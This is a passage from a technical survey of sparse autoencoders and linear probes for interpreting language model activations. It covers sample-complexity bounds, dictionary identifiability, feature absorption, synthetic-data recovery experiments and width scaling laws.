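where p* is the best linear probe, the activations x are Gaussian with mean zero, and the noise is independent of x with variance s². The best probe then has a mean squared error of s². A probe fitted to n labelled examples does worse, and its expected excess error is

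s² d/(n − d − 1)

as long as n is greater than d + 1.

To derive this, let X be the matrix whose rows are the n activations, and let e be the vector of noise values. The fitted probe differs from p* by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe. On a new input, this difference adds an average squared error of s² times the trace of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. For Gaussian data, the average of that trace is d/(n − d − 1). Σ cancels, so the average added error is the same whether the activations vary equally in all directions or mostly in a few.

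With 4,096 dimensions, the excess is about 1.0s² for 8,192 labels, 0.11s² for 40,960 and 0.01s² for 409,600. Once there are many more labels than dimensions, ten times as many labels cut the excess to about a tenth.

The formula also links estimation error to approximation error, because the variance s² covers everything that the best linear probe gets wrong, including interference from other features. A concept that is hard to read linearly therefore also takes more labels to learn. This is only a rough guide, since interference isn't truly independent noise.

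With fewer labels than dimensions, infinitely many probes fit the training labels perfectly, and least squares does not choose between them. Ridge regression, a form of regularisation, adds a penalty λ‖p‖² to the squared error, and as λ shrinks towards zero it selects the shortest probe that fits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions. The shortest probe lies in the span of the 1,000 training activations, which on average contains 1,000/4,096 of the squared length of p*. The probe therefore misses on average 76 per cent of the variance that p* would explain, and noise adds another 0.32 times s² to its squared error.

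Regularisation works much better when the solutions it favours suit the data. If p* lies within 100 known directions, a probe confined to them has an excess error of only 0.11 times s² with the same 1,000 labels. Ridge has a similar effect when activations vary mostly in a few directions, because it shrinks the probe most along the others. An L1 penalty suits a concept that depends on only a few entries of x. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central lesson of the field that structure such as sparsity can make estimation possible even when dimensions outnumber samples. But if p* lies partly outside the favoured directions, favouring them also introduces approximation error.

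### Samples for a good reconstruction

A dictionary of m directions in d dimensions has dm numbers to learn. Vainsencher and colleagues bound how much worse it can do on new data than on its n training samples. They assume activations of length 1 and codes whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most λ. With high probability, and for every dictionary of unit directions at once, the expected error exceeds the training error by at most about

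√(dm ln(4λ√n)/(2n)).

The proof replaces the infinite set of dictionaries with a finite grid. Two dictionaries with similar directions have similar errors on every input, so it is enough to control the error at each grid point. A grid of precision ε needs at most (4λ/ε)^(dm) points. The factor dm in the bound comes from the logarithm of this number, which is dm log(4λ/ε).

For 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, dm is about 268 million. With λ = 10, the bound is 1.4 for a billion samples, which is uninformative because an all-zero code already has an error of 1. For 100 billion samples, the bound is 0.15. The bound covers every possible distribution of activations, so the true gap may be much smaller, and only measured scaling curves can show how much.

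Vainsencher and colleagues prove a similar bound for codes with at most k active latents, but only for dictionaries that are close to orthogonal. For each direction in the dictionary, the k largest overlaps with other directions must add up to less than about 1. Random directions don't meet this condition in the example above with k = 100, because the 100 largest overlaps add up to more than 5.

They also show that the gap can shrink faster, roughly as 1/n, if the bound multiplies the training error by a constant slightly above 1. The other constants in this bound are too large for practical use. Without the multiplier, 1/√n is the best possible rate in at least one case, k-means clustering, which resembles a dictionary with one active latent per input.

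Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, extend the slower rate to many other penalties and kinds of dictionary. They also turn it into a bound on estimation error. Let η be the largest gap between training error and expected error for any dictionary, let D̂ be the best dictionary on the training sample, and let D* be the best one overall. Then:

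1. The expected error of D̂ is at most its training error plus η.
2. The training error of D̂ is at most that of D*, because D̂ is the best on the sample.
3. The training error of D* is at most its expected error plus η.

So R(D̂) − R(D*) is at most 2η, which shrinks as √(log n/n). This difference is the estimation error, the middle term of the three-part split. The bound assumes that training finds the best dictionary for the sample and that every input gets its best code. SAE training meets neither assumption, so it also has optimisation error and inference error, which the bound leaves out.

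### Samples for the true dictionary

A dictionary can reconstruct as well as D* without resembling the true dictionary. Suppose two features always occur together, with varying strengths, and the learned dictionary has two latents. The features' activations fill part of a plane, and infinitely many pairs of directions can reconstruct all of them. More samples locate the plane more precisely but never identify the right pair.

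Recovery therefore needs assumptions about how features occur. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) assume that each sample combines k randomly chosen directions from a true dictionary, plus noise. They study the sparse coding objective with an L1 penalty, using the best code for each sample. If the overlap between directions and the noise are both small enough, then with high probability the objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. On the order of dm³ samples are sufficient for this result.

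For the dictionary of 65,536 latents, dm³ is about 10¹⁸, compared with 268 million for dm. The size of dm³ is due to the method of proof as much as to the problem. Gribonval and colleagues list other results for noiseless data that need only about m² log m samples, or even m log(dm), under different assumptions and with special algorithms. If all constants are one, these are about 50 billion and 1.3 million samples for this dictionary.

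Even with unlimited data, noise limits how close the minimum is guaranteed to be to the true dictionary, because it forces the penalty to stay above a certain size and the penalty shifts the minimum away. Without noise, the penalty can shrink towards zero and the minimum can come arbitrarily close to the true dictionary.

The theorem is far from applying to a real SAE. With its explicit constants, 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions fail its conditions even for k = 1. It also requires the signs of active features to be uncorrelated, which rules out features that only take positive values when active, the kind that most SAEs are designed to find. And it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the good minimum rather than another.

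### Ties between codes and between dictionaries

Even a perfectly learned dictionary may not determine the codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) constructs a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but uses different latents on some inputs. The construction puts four directions in one plane. For example, with unit directions along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the first two reproduce the input (1, 1) with weights of 1 each, and the last two reproduce it with weights of 0.745 each. Both codes use two latents and have no error, but they share no latents.

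An L1 penalty would select the second code because its weights have the smaller sum, but that code isn't necessarily the true one. Nelson and colleagues note that this ambiguity is well known in sparse coding. Their theorem shows that getting the same dictionary from every training run wouldn't guarantee the same codes. However, it concerns a dictionary constructed to produce this ambiguity, so it doesn't show that trained SAEs have the same problem.

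Different dictionaries can also reach nearly the same loss. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a loss that covers both SAEs and transcoders, for features so rare that almost no input contains two. The loss is then nearly zero whenever the SAE or transcoder correctly reproduces each feature's direction when that feature appears alone. If there are more latents than features, many solutions do this.

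A small example has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents at 45, −45 and 135 degrees. The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each latent and sets negative results to zero. Feature 1 activates the first two latents with weights of 0.707, and their weighted sum is exactly (1, 0). Feature 2 activates the first and third with the same weights, and their weighted sum is exactly (0, 1). The reconstruction is perfect, but every latent is 45 degrees away from the nearest feature, and the first latent responds to both features.

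This solution uses two latents where one would do, so a budget of k = 1 would rule it out and an L1 penalty would discourage it. In practice, feature recovery depends a lot on how training enforces sparsity. On a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features, Tang and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered 85 per cent of them at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95, while a ReLU SAE recovered none.

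### Training that gets stuck

Training can also stop at a solution that is worse than the best one. Tang and colleagues study partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features.

Their example has the same two perpendicular features, only one of which is active at a time, and two latents. Latent 1 responds to both features with a weight of 1, and latent 2 never responds. The best output for latent 1 is the average of the two features, (½, ½). This gives a squared error of ½ for each feature, or 1 in total, while the best solution has no error. Because latent 2 never responds, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and so does not learn to represent either feature.

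Tang and colleagues prove that whenever an encoder can divide the features among latents so that some latent responds to several, that division has a partial minimum of this kind. The proof doesn't establish how often training ends up in one. A partial minimum need not be a local minimum, so gradient descent, which changes the encoder and decoder together, may escape it. In an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, reinitialising silent latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. That fits the theory, but extra working latents should lower the loss anyway.

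### Objectives that prefer the wrong features

Even perfect training may produce wrong features if the best solution to the training objective is wrong, which happens when the SAE is allowed too few active latents per input. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 10 per cent of inputs, occur together on another 10 per cent, and are both absent from the rest. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input, and its offset is zero. If its latents match the true directions, it loses one feature whenever both are present, so its mean squared error is 0.1.

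If we tilt the second direction towards the first by an angle φ, the error on feature 2 alone rises from 0 to sin²φ, but the error on the pair falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2φ. For small angles, the increase grows as φ² and the decrease as φ, so a slight tilt always lowers the mean squared error, and the true dictionary is not a local minimum. At the best angle, about 32 degrees, the mean squared error is 0.038.

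Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general result of this kind and demonstrate it on synthetic data. In one test with five perpendicular features, an average of two were active per input, and the first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution but moved away from it, and its latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents picked up a negative component of the first feature instead.

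In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. All the features in these tests were perpendicular, so superposition did not cause this result.

An L0 that is too high also produces mixed features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents were still correct in that case, while an L0 that was too low damaged every latent. The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. Training that began with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 found the right features, but training that began at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover.

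Feature absorption is a related failure that affects general concepts with special cases. Every border collie is a dog, so the "dog" feature is active whenever "border collie" is. If the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the true code has two weights that add up to 2. A dictionary can instead replace the "border collie" direction with one halfway between the two, and encode the same input with a single weight of 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and the code is sparser, but the "dog" latent no longer activates on border collies, so a researcher who used it to detect dogs would miss them.

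*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives absorption from the combination of an L1 penalty and non-negative weights, without assuming that the data have true features. It also explains splitting, in which a wider dictionary breaks a general feature into narrower ones, and shows that splitting can eventually stop as the dictionary grows. Tang and colleagues instead explain absorption as a partial minimum where training gets stuck. Better optimisation would help an SAE that is stuck, but in the border collie example the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so better optimisation would make absorption more likely.

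A similar failure can come from how the network stores features rather than from the SAE. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the optimal SAE can shrink features or lose them. In one of their examples, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, and the three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 1, the weakest, appears to be the strongest, and feature 3 disappears. The reconstruction is still exact, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

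### Conditions for recovery, and remedies

Cui and colleagues prove that recovery does hold when features are extremely sparse. As the chance that a feature is active approaches zero, the true directions become an optimal solution, and the only one if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. But the proof requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, or 8,192 in 4,096 dimensions, so the result can't cover a network that stores a million features in that space.

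Nelson and colleagues prove a result that allows for more features, but it shows when two SAEs agree with each other rather than when an SAE recovers the true features. It assumes that both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with little error. The directions they use must also satisfy a version of the restricted isometry property that applies only to combinations of latents that occur in the data, and features must appear in varied combinations and with varied strengths. Under these assumptions, the two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents, and the differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof by computer, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

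Their modified SAE allows negative weights, penalises overlap between latents that are likely to be active together, and computes the code in five steps instead of one. Repeated runs of it agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the five-step version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs they compared, but its dictionaries agreed least between runs.

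Other remedies change the sparsity or the loss:

- **Choosing a better L0.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare the average overlap between dictionary directions, which should be low when latents don't mix features. In their synthetic test it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also where probes on a few latents worked best. Many public SAEs use an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the exact optimum, and it could mislead if the true features themselves overlap.
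- **Anchoring known features.** Tang and colleagues add a penalty that holds some latents close to directions already known to be meaningful, such as the average activation for a labelled class. On their benchmark, this raised a BatchTopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.8 to 89.4 per cent.
- **Reweighting the loss.** Cui and colleagues give less weight to dimensions that mix more features. In Pythia-160M, this raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The score measures how well a language model can describe what activates a latent, so it is only indirect evidence of recovery.

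### Where these failures fall in the split

Of these failures, only getting stuck during optimisation necessarily adds to reconstruction error. This optimisation error belongs to the middle term, and more data would not remove it. It is still hard to detect in a real network, because nobody knows the error of the best dictionary.

A tie adds nothing to approximation, estimation or inference error. With a tight sparsity budget, however, the true dictionary in the tilting example has an estimation error of at least 0.062 when error is measured by reconstruction.

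If the split instead measures feature recovery, ties between dictionaries, mixing and absorption all add to estimation error, which can be large even with unlimited data. A tie between codes for the same dictionary counts as inference error, since the encoder has produced the wrong code. The lost features in Cui and colleagues' example count as approximation error, because no dictionary or encoder could recover them.

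The problem remains when an SAE is tested inside the language model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with their SAE reconstructions and use the result to bound the original model's prediction loss. Part of the bound comes from the limited number of test samples, N, and shrinks as 1/√N. The change in loss caused by the reconstruction does not shrink with N, and neither does the share of inputs that need latents absent from an earlier calibration sample. They make no claim about whether individual latents are interpretable. Two dictionaries that produce identical reconstructions would change the model's predictions in the same way, even if one contained all the true features and the other contained none.

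## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so when an SAE gives a wrong code, it is hard to tell whether the error comes from the dictionary or the encoder. Synthetic data avoid this problem. A researcher invents a true dictionary A, draws sparse codes z, computes the activations x = Az and trains an SAE on x alone. The researcher can then compare the SAE's dictionary with A and its codes with z.

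Replacing the encoder with per-sample inference on the same dictionary measures inference error. Because the true dictionary A is known, the researcher can also measure the learned dictionary's error by keeping per-sample inference and replacing the learned dictionary with A. Most of these experiments give the SAE as many latents as there are true features, so A is one of the dictionaries it could learn. In those experiments, nearly all of the dictionary's error is estimation error, including optimisation error.

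The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect. Researchers compute it on either the codes or the dictionary directions, and the two scores can differ a lot.

### Known codes, known dictionary, neither known

O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders on a small problem with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. With its constant set to one, the compressed sensing formula k log(N/k) gives about 5 dimensions, so 8 should be more than enough for a good decoder. They ran the problem in three settings, each giving the encoders less information than the one before.

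In the first setting, the true codes are known and the encoder is trained to predict them, so no dictionary has to be learned. The experiment compared the standard SAE encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have at least one extra layer between input and output. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached a final MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder's. Both were trained on the same examples with the same target, so the gap comes mainly from the form of the encoder. The gap was slightly wider in a larger run with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples. That run also supplied the true codes, so it provides no evidence about learning a dictionary at that size.

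In the second setting, the true dictionary is known and the encoder learns to reconstruct activations using it. MLPs again outperformed the SAE encoder by nearly 10 per cent, and per-sample inference performed best.

In the third setting, the method has to learn both the dictionary and the codes from 1,024 training samples. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored over 10 per cent higher on the codes than any other method. The hybrid, which combines an SAE's dictionary with per-sample inference, did about as well as the plain SAE, even though per-sample inference had scored best with the true dictionary.

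The encoder also affected the dictionary. MLPs and sparse coding learned dictionaries that matched the true one about 10 per cent better than the SAE's did. An experiment that changes the encoder only after training can't detect this effect.

The experiments used simple versions of each method. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders, and a standard dictionary-learning package clearly outperformed their own sparse coding implementation. The sizes of the gaps between methods are therefore less reliable than their direction.

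### New combinations of familiar features

A tool may work well on the combinations of features in its training data and fail on others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests this by withholding some combinations from training. The task is to tell whether the strength of feature 1 is above 0.5. Feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. Training also includes inputs without feature 1, whose features are drawn from the whole list, so the test contains new pairings with feature 1 but no new features.

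The smallest case has three features in a plane. Training contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the test contains the pair (1, 3). Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, and active features have strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A linear probe that is perfect in training must have a response of 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. Because the three directions add up to zero, its response to feature 3 must be −1. This causes no errors in training, where features 1 and 3 never occur together. On the test pair, the probe's output is z₁ − z₃, so it misses three quarters of the inputs on which feature 1 is above 0.5. Its accuracy falls from 100 to 62.5 per cent.

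Per-sample inference avoids this problem. All three directions appeared in training, and the sparsest code for a test input correctly uses features 1 and 3.

Even a powerful one-pass encoder can fail here. When *Stop Probing, Start Coding* added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder in this three-feature case, the codes became nearly perfect on the training pairs. They were completely wrong on the test pair, because the encoder represented every input with a pair from training. The test inputs lie in a part of the plane that contains no training inputs, so training doesn't determine what the encoder does there. Low inference error on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee low inference error on new combinations of features.

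### The oracle dictionary, from 50 to 10,000 features

The larger experiments use FISTA, a standard algorithm for per-sample inference. At each step, it adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks all the code's weights and sets small ones to zero. When given the true dictionary, FISTA serves as an oracle, showing how well a method could do if it had learned the dictionary perfectly.

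*Stop Probing, Start Coding* varies the number of features, N, from 50 to 10,000, with k = 10 active at a time. The number of dimensions grows with N as compressed sensing requires. For 100 features it is 47, or about 2k ln(N/k), and the same formula gives about 140 for 10,000 features.

In the paper's results, the oracle had an MCC of at least 0.95 at every size and an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations, though the paper's conclusion gives the oracle's MCC as 0.83 or above. The SAEs' MCC was between 0.2 and 0.5. Since the oracle used the same activations, superposition itself can't explain the SAEs' failure.

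Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary, came between the two. With up to 500 features, it predicted the label on new combinations more accurately than a linear probe (0.92 against 0.83). The paper's conclusion extends this success to 1,000 features. By 10,000 features its MCC had dropped to about 0.3, though it did about equally well on new and familiar combinations.

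*Stop Probing, Start Coding* concludes that dictionary learning does not yet scale. But every run in its sweep used 5,000 training samples, so problems with more features had less data per feature. With ten active features per sample, each feature occurs about 100 times when there are 500 features and about five times when there are 10,000.

A dictionary with at least as many latents as samples can also memorise the data by storing each training activation as its own direction, so that one latent reconstructs each activation perfectly. This solution even has a lower L1 penalty than the true one. If the true directions have length 1, the memorised code has a single weight of about 1.8, while the ten true weights add up to about 5. At 5,000 features and above, failure to find the true dictionary may therefore be ordinary estimation error, which more samples would reduce.

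### More samples

A second sweep instead varied the number of samples, from 100 to 100,000, with 100 features in 47 dimensions. Classical dictionary learning improved from an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 samples to about 0.98 with 1,000, and then levelled off. Estimation error shrank with more data, as the theory predicts, but much faster than the safest guarantee. If the constants are one, the dm³ bound from the previous section is 47 million samples here, and the more optimistic m log(dm) is about 850.

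SAEs did not catch up with classical dictionary learning, even with a hundred times more data than it needed. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC between 0.35 and 0.45. The JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1, which suggests that its training converged to a bad solution. The extra data did not help any of them much, so their remaining error can't be due to a shortage of samples.

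*Stop Probing, Start Coding* calls the whole difference between SAEs and per-sample methods an amortisation gap, but the methods in its sweep differ in both dictionary and inference. The difference could come from the encoder or from poor optimisation of the dictionary. Separating the two requires changing the inference method while keeping the dictionary fixed, or the reverse.

### Swapping the encoder on a frozen dictionary

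*Stop Probing, Start Coding* freezes a trained SAE's dictionary and computes the codes in three ways: with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's output. For most SAEs, all three gave an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which used the same inference but learned its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems.

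The dictionary's columns had the right lengths but the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, their cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.2 to 0.35. By the rule above, this problem has about 125 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the closest of 5,000 random directions to a true direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with it. These dictionaries may therefore be no better than random ones, and no method of inference could find the true features with them.

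FISTA's penalty might also have caused the poor result, because it was 1,000 times larger than the one used in SAE training. But trying a range of other penalties changed the result only a little. At the best setting with 5,000 features, FISTA raised the MCC of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the oracle's.

TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 features, its dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true one, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. FISTA on that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations, so the encoder was responsible for a large part of this SAE's failure.

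Starting from a TopK dictionary also sped up classical dictionary learning, which reached an MCC of 0.94 in five rounds, compared with about 50 from a random start. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 features.

### Why one paper blames the encoder and the other the dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues emphasise the encoder, whereas the preprint of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* calls the dictionary the bottleneck. The paper's abstract in the conference proceedings, however, agrees with O'Neill and colleagues. It attributes the failures to amortisation and reports that per-sample inference "substantially improves" performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary.

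The experimental results are more consistent than these summaries suggest. O'Neill and colleagues supply the true codes or the true dictionary in two of their three settings, so only the encoder can introduce error. In the third setting, the SAE had to learn its dictionary, and changing the inference afterwards barely helped, as in the frozen-dictionary experiment.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) make the same swap on dictionaries of very different quality. Their activations have 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each, from a total that ranges from 3,072 to 12,288. Each SAE was trained on a million samples. The table shows their results when all features are equally common, so that even in the largest problem each feature occurred nearly 5,000 times. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the encoder's shortfall from a perfect MCC of 1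 that per-sample inference removed.

| SAE | True features | Cosine similarity of dictionary to truth | MCC with SAE encoder | MCC with per-sample inference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
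| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

Better inference is worthwhile only when the dictionary is nearly right. At a cosine similarity of about 0.98, inference error accounts for most of the shortfall in MCC. At about 0.8, dictionary error accounts for most of it, and below 0.4 for almost all of it. Reconstruction is a poor guide to which case applies. The TopK SAE with 9,216 features explained 40 per cent of the variance despite having almost none of the right features, and per-sample inference raised that to 43 per cent without improving the MCC.

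The encoder may still be why a dictionary is bad. During training, the codes determine how each direction in the dictionary changes, so wrong codes move the directions the wrong way and add to estimation error. Choi and colleagues therefore removed the encoder from training and used FISTA to compute the codes before every dictionary update. Their method recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including those where SAEs failed.

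That result also makes it more plausible that sample size explains the earlier sweep, since per-sample dictionary learning succeeded with 12,288 features when it had a million samples. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of inference, because the method also refits the weights without the L1 penalty, to undo shrinkage, and penalises latents that are active together if their directions are too similar. Either change could account for part of the gain.

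### A good dictionary whose latents never activate

A score for the dictionary alone can miss a complete failure of the encoder. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then checked whether the matching latent was ever active when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matching latents never were, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

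One cause is superposition itself, because a network often stores two rarely active features in opposite directions. The latent for one of them then has a cosine similarity of −1 with the other, which counts as a perfect match if the score ignores the sign. But when the second feature is active, it makes the latent's pre-activation negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Better training did not remove this failure. Scores that ignore the sign can therefore overstate recovery, and the dictionary and the codes need separate scores.

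### Uneven, correlated and hierarchical features

Most of the experiments so far make every feature equally common and independent of the others. Features in real text are probably neither, and this affects how much of the error comes from inference and how much from learning the dictionary. When O'Neill and colleagues made some features much more common and stronger than others, the best MCC rose from about 0.75 to 0.85 with a known dictionary, but fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when the dictionary had to be learned too. Uneven frequencies seem to make inference easier and dictionary learning harder, as one would expect if rare features provide few examples to learn from. Choi and colleagues also found that SAEs recovered less as frequencies became more uneven.

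Other tests also show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of feature recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. (A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, which encourages it to put general features there.) A TopK SAE found nearly all of the directions in one of the two data settings, so recovery was possible in that setting.

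Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data in which some features occur only together with others. Theory for two such features predicts that the optimal solution merges them. None of the SAEs merged the features or recovered the full dictionary. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly but used about ten times too many active latents, and the latents' directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature. Plascencia suggests that trained SAEs need not reach the theoretical optimum.

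*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has the most realistic of these data sets. It contains 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. Some features are more frequent than others, some are correlated, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Approximation error is therefore no longer close to zero, since even the best dictionary of this size must leave features out or mix them.

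No SAE fully recovered the features with 200 million training samples. The best ones detected individual features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. Unlike a probe, which learns from labels which feature to detect, an SAE has to discover the features from reconstruction alone.

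This benchmark also shows that better inference can improve reconstruction without improving feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs replace the one-pass encoder with a search that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction of all the SAEs but recovered the features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlapped more, which gave the search more ways to build a good reconstruction from the wrong latents.

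This does not necessarily contradict the success of Choi and colleagues. Matching pursuit never revises a weight unless it picks the same latent again. If two features with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are both active at strength 1, it gives the first a weight of 1.5, whereas FISTA adjusts both weights together. The data differ too. Choi and colleagues used one latent for every true feature, with no correlations or hierarchy, so mixing features would have done little to improve reconstruction. On the benchmark, mixing could improve reconstruction in several ways, and better inference may have made it more effective.

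Nobody knows which of these data sets is closest to a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy without measurements from a language model, and they assumed that every feature is a single direction. In their main ranking, Matryoshka SAEs were best on feature quality and matching pursuit was best on reconstruction, and this held under most of the changes they tried. But when they made the strengths of active features more variable, the oldest design, the SAE with an L1 penalty, matched the true directions best.

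## Scaling studies of dictionary width and training data

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't score its SAEs against them. They can measure how reconstruction error changes as the dictionary gets wider or as training uses more activations. Approximation error should fall with width, and estimation error with data. A scaling law summarises these measurements in a formula, which usually has a constant and a term that shrinks as width grows, and sometimes a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The constant, called the error floor, is the error that the formula predicts will remain however large the dictionary or the dataset.

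### A width law with a floor

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. They trained each SAE until its error had nearly stopped falling and then fitted the formula

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

Here L is the fraction of variance unexplained, n is the number of latents and k is the number active on each input. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and B(k) is the floor. The fitted constants are

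A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)
α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k
B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

For k = 32, these give a floor of 0.20 and a width exponent of 0.16, so halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents. An SAE with 131,072 latents would leave 0.42 of the variance unexplained. One with 16 million, the largest size that Gao and colleagues trained, would leave 0.30, and two thirds of that would be the floor. Allowing more active latents improves both terms. At k = 128, the exponent is 0.22 and the floor is 0.18. The law holds only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

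Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that part of each activation may be noise with no structure for a dictionary to learn. *The Geometric Wall* recounts that in their test on pure Gaussian noise, the width exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from the small language model GPT-2. With the noise exponent, making a dictionary 1,000 times wider lowers its error by only 24 per cent, so the error from such noise would look constant in any feasible experiment.

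Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent in every possible direction, and a single active latent would then reproduce any activation exactly. The approximation error therefore goes to zero with width even at k = 1, so the floor B(k) can't be the error of an infinitely wide dictionary. It is only the value that the error seems to approach over the widths researchers have tried. Researchers would also learn nothing about the network from an infinitely wide dictionary, so reducing the error by adding width isn't always progress.

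A similar law holds for text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the error fell with an exponent that rose from 0.12 to 0.18 as k increased. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.13 at k = 16 and 0.19 at k = 64. The match is partly coincidental, because the embedding fit has no floor, and omitting a floor lowers the exponent.

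Wider dictionaries also took longer to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary width, so doubling the width required about 1.6 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens per latent would approach zero.

### What a dictionary does with extra latents

A wider dictionary can represent features that it previously missed, or it can represent the same features more finely. Michaud and colleagues treat the choice as a budgeting problem, using a model that they adapted from work on the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then a sum over features,

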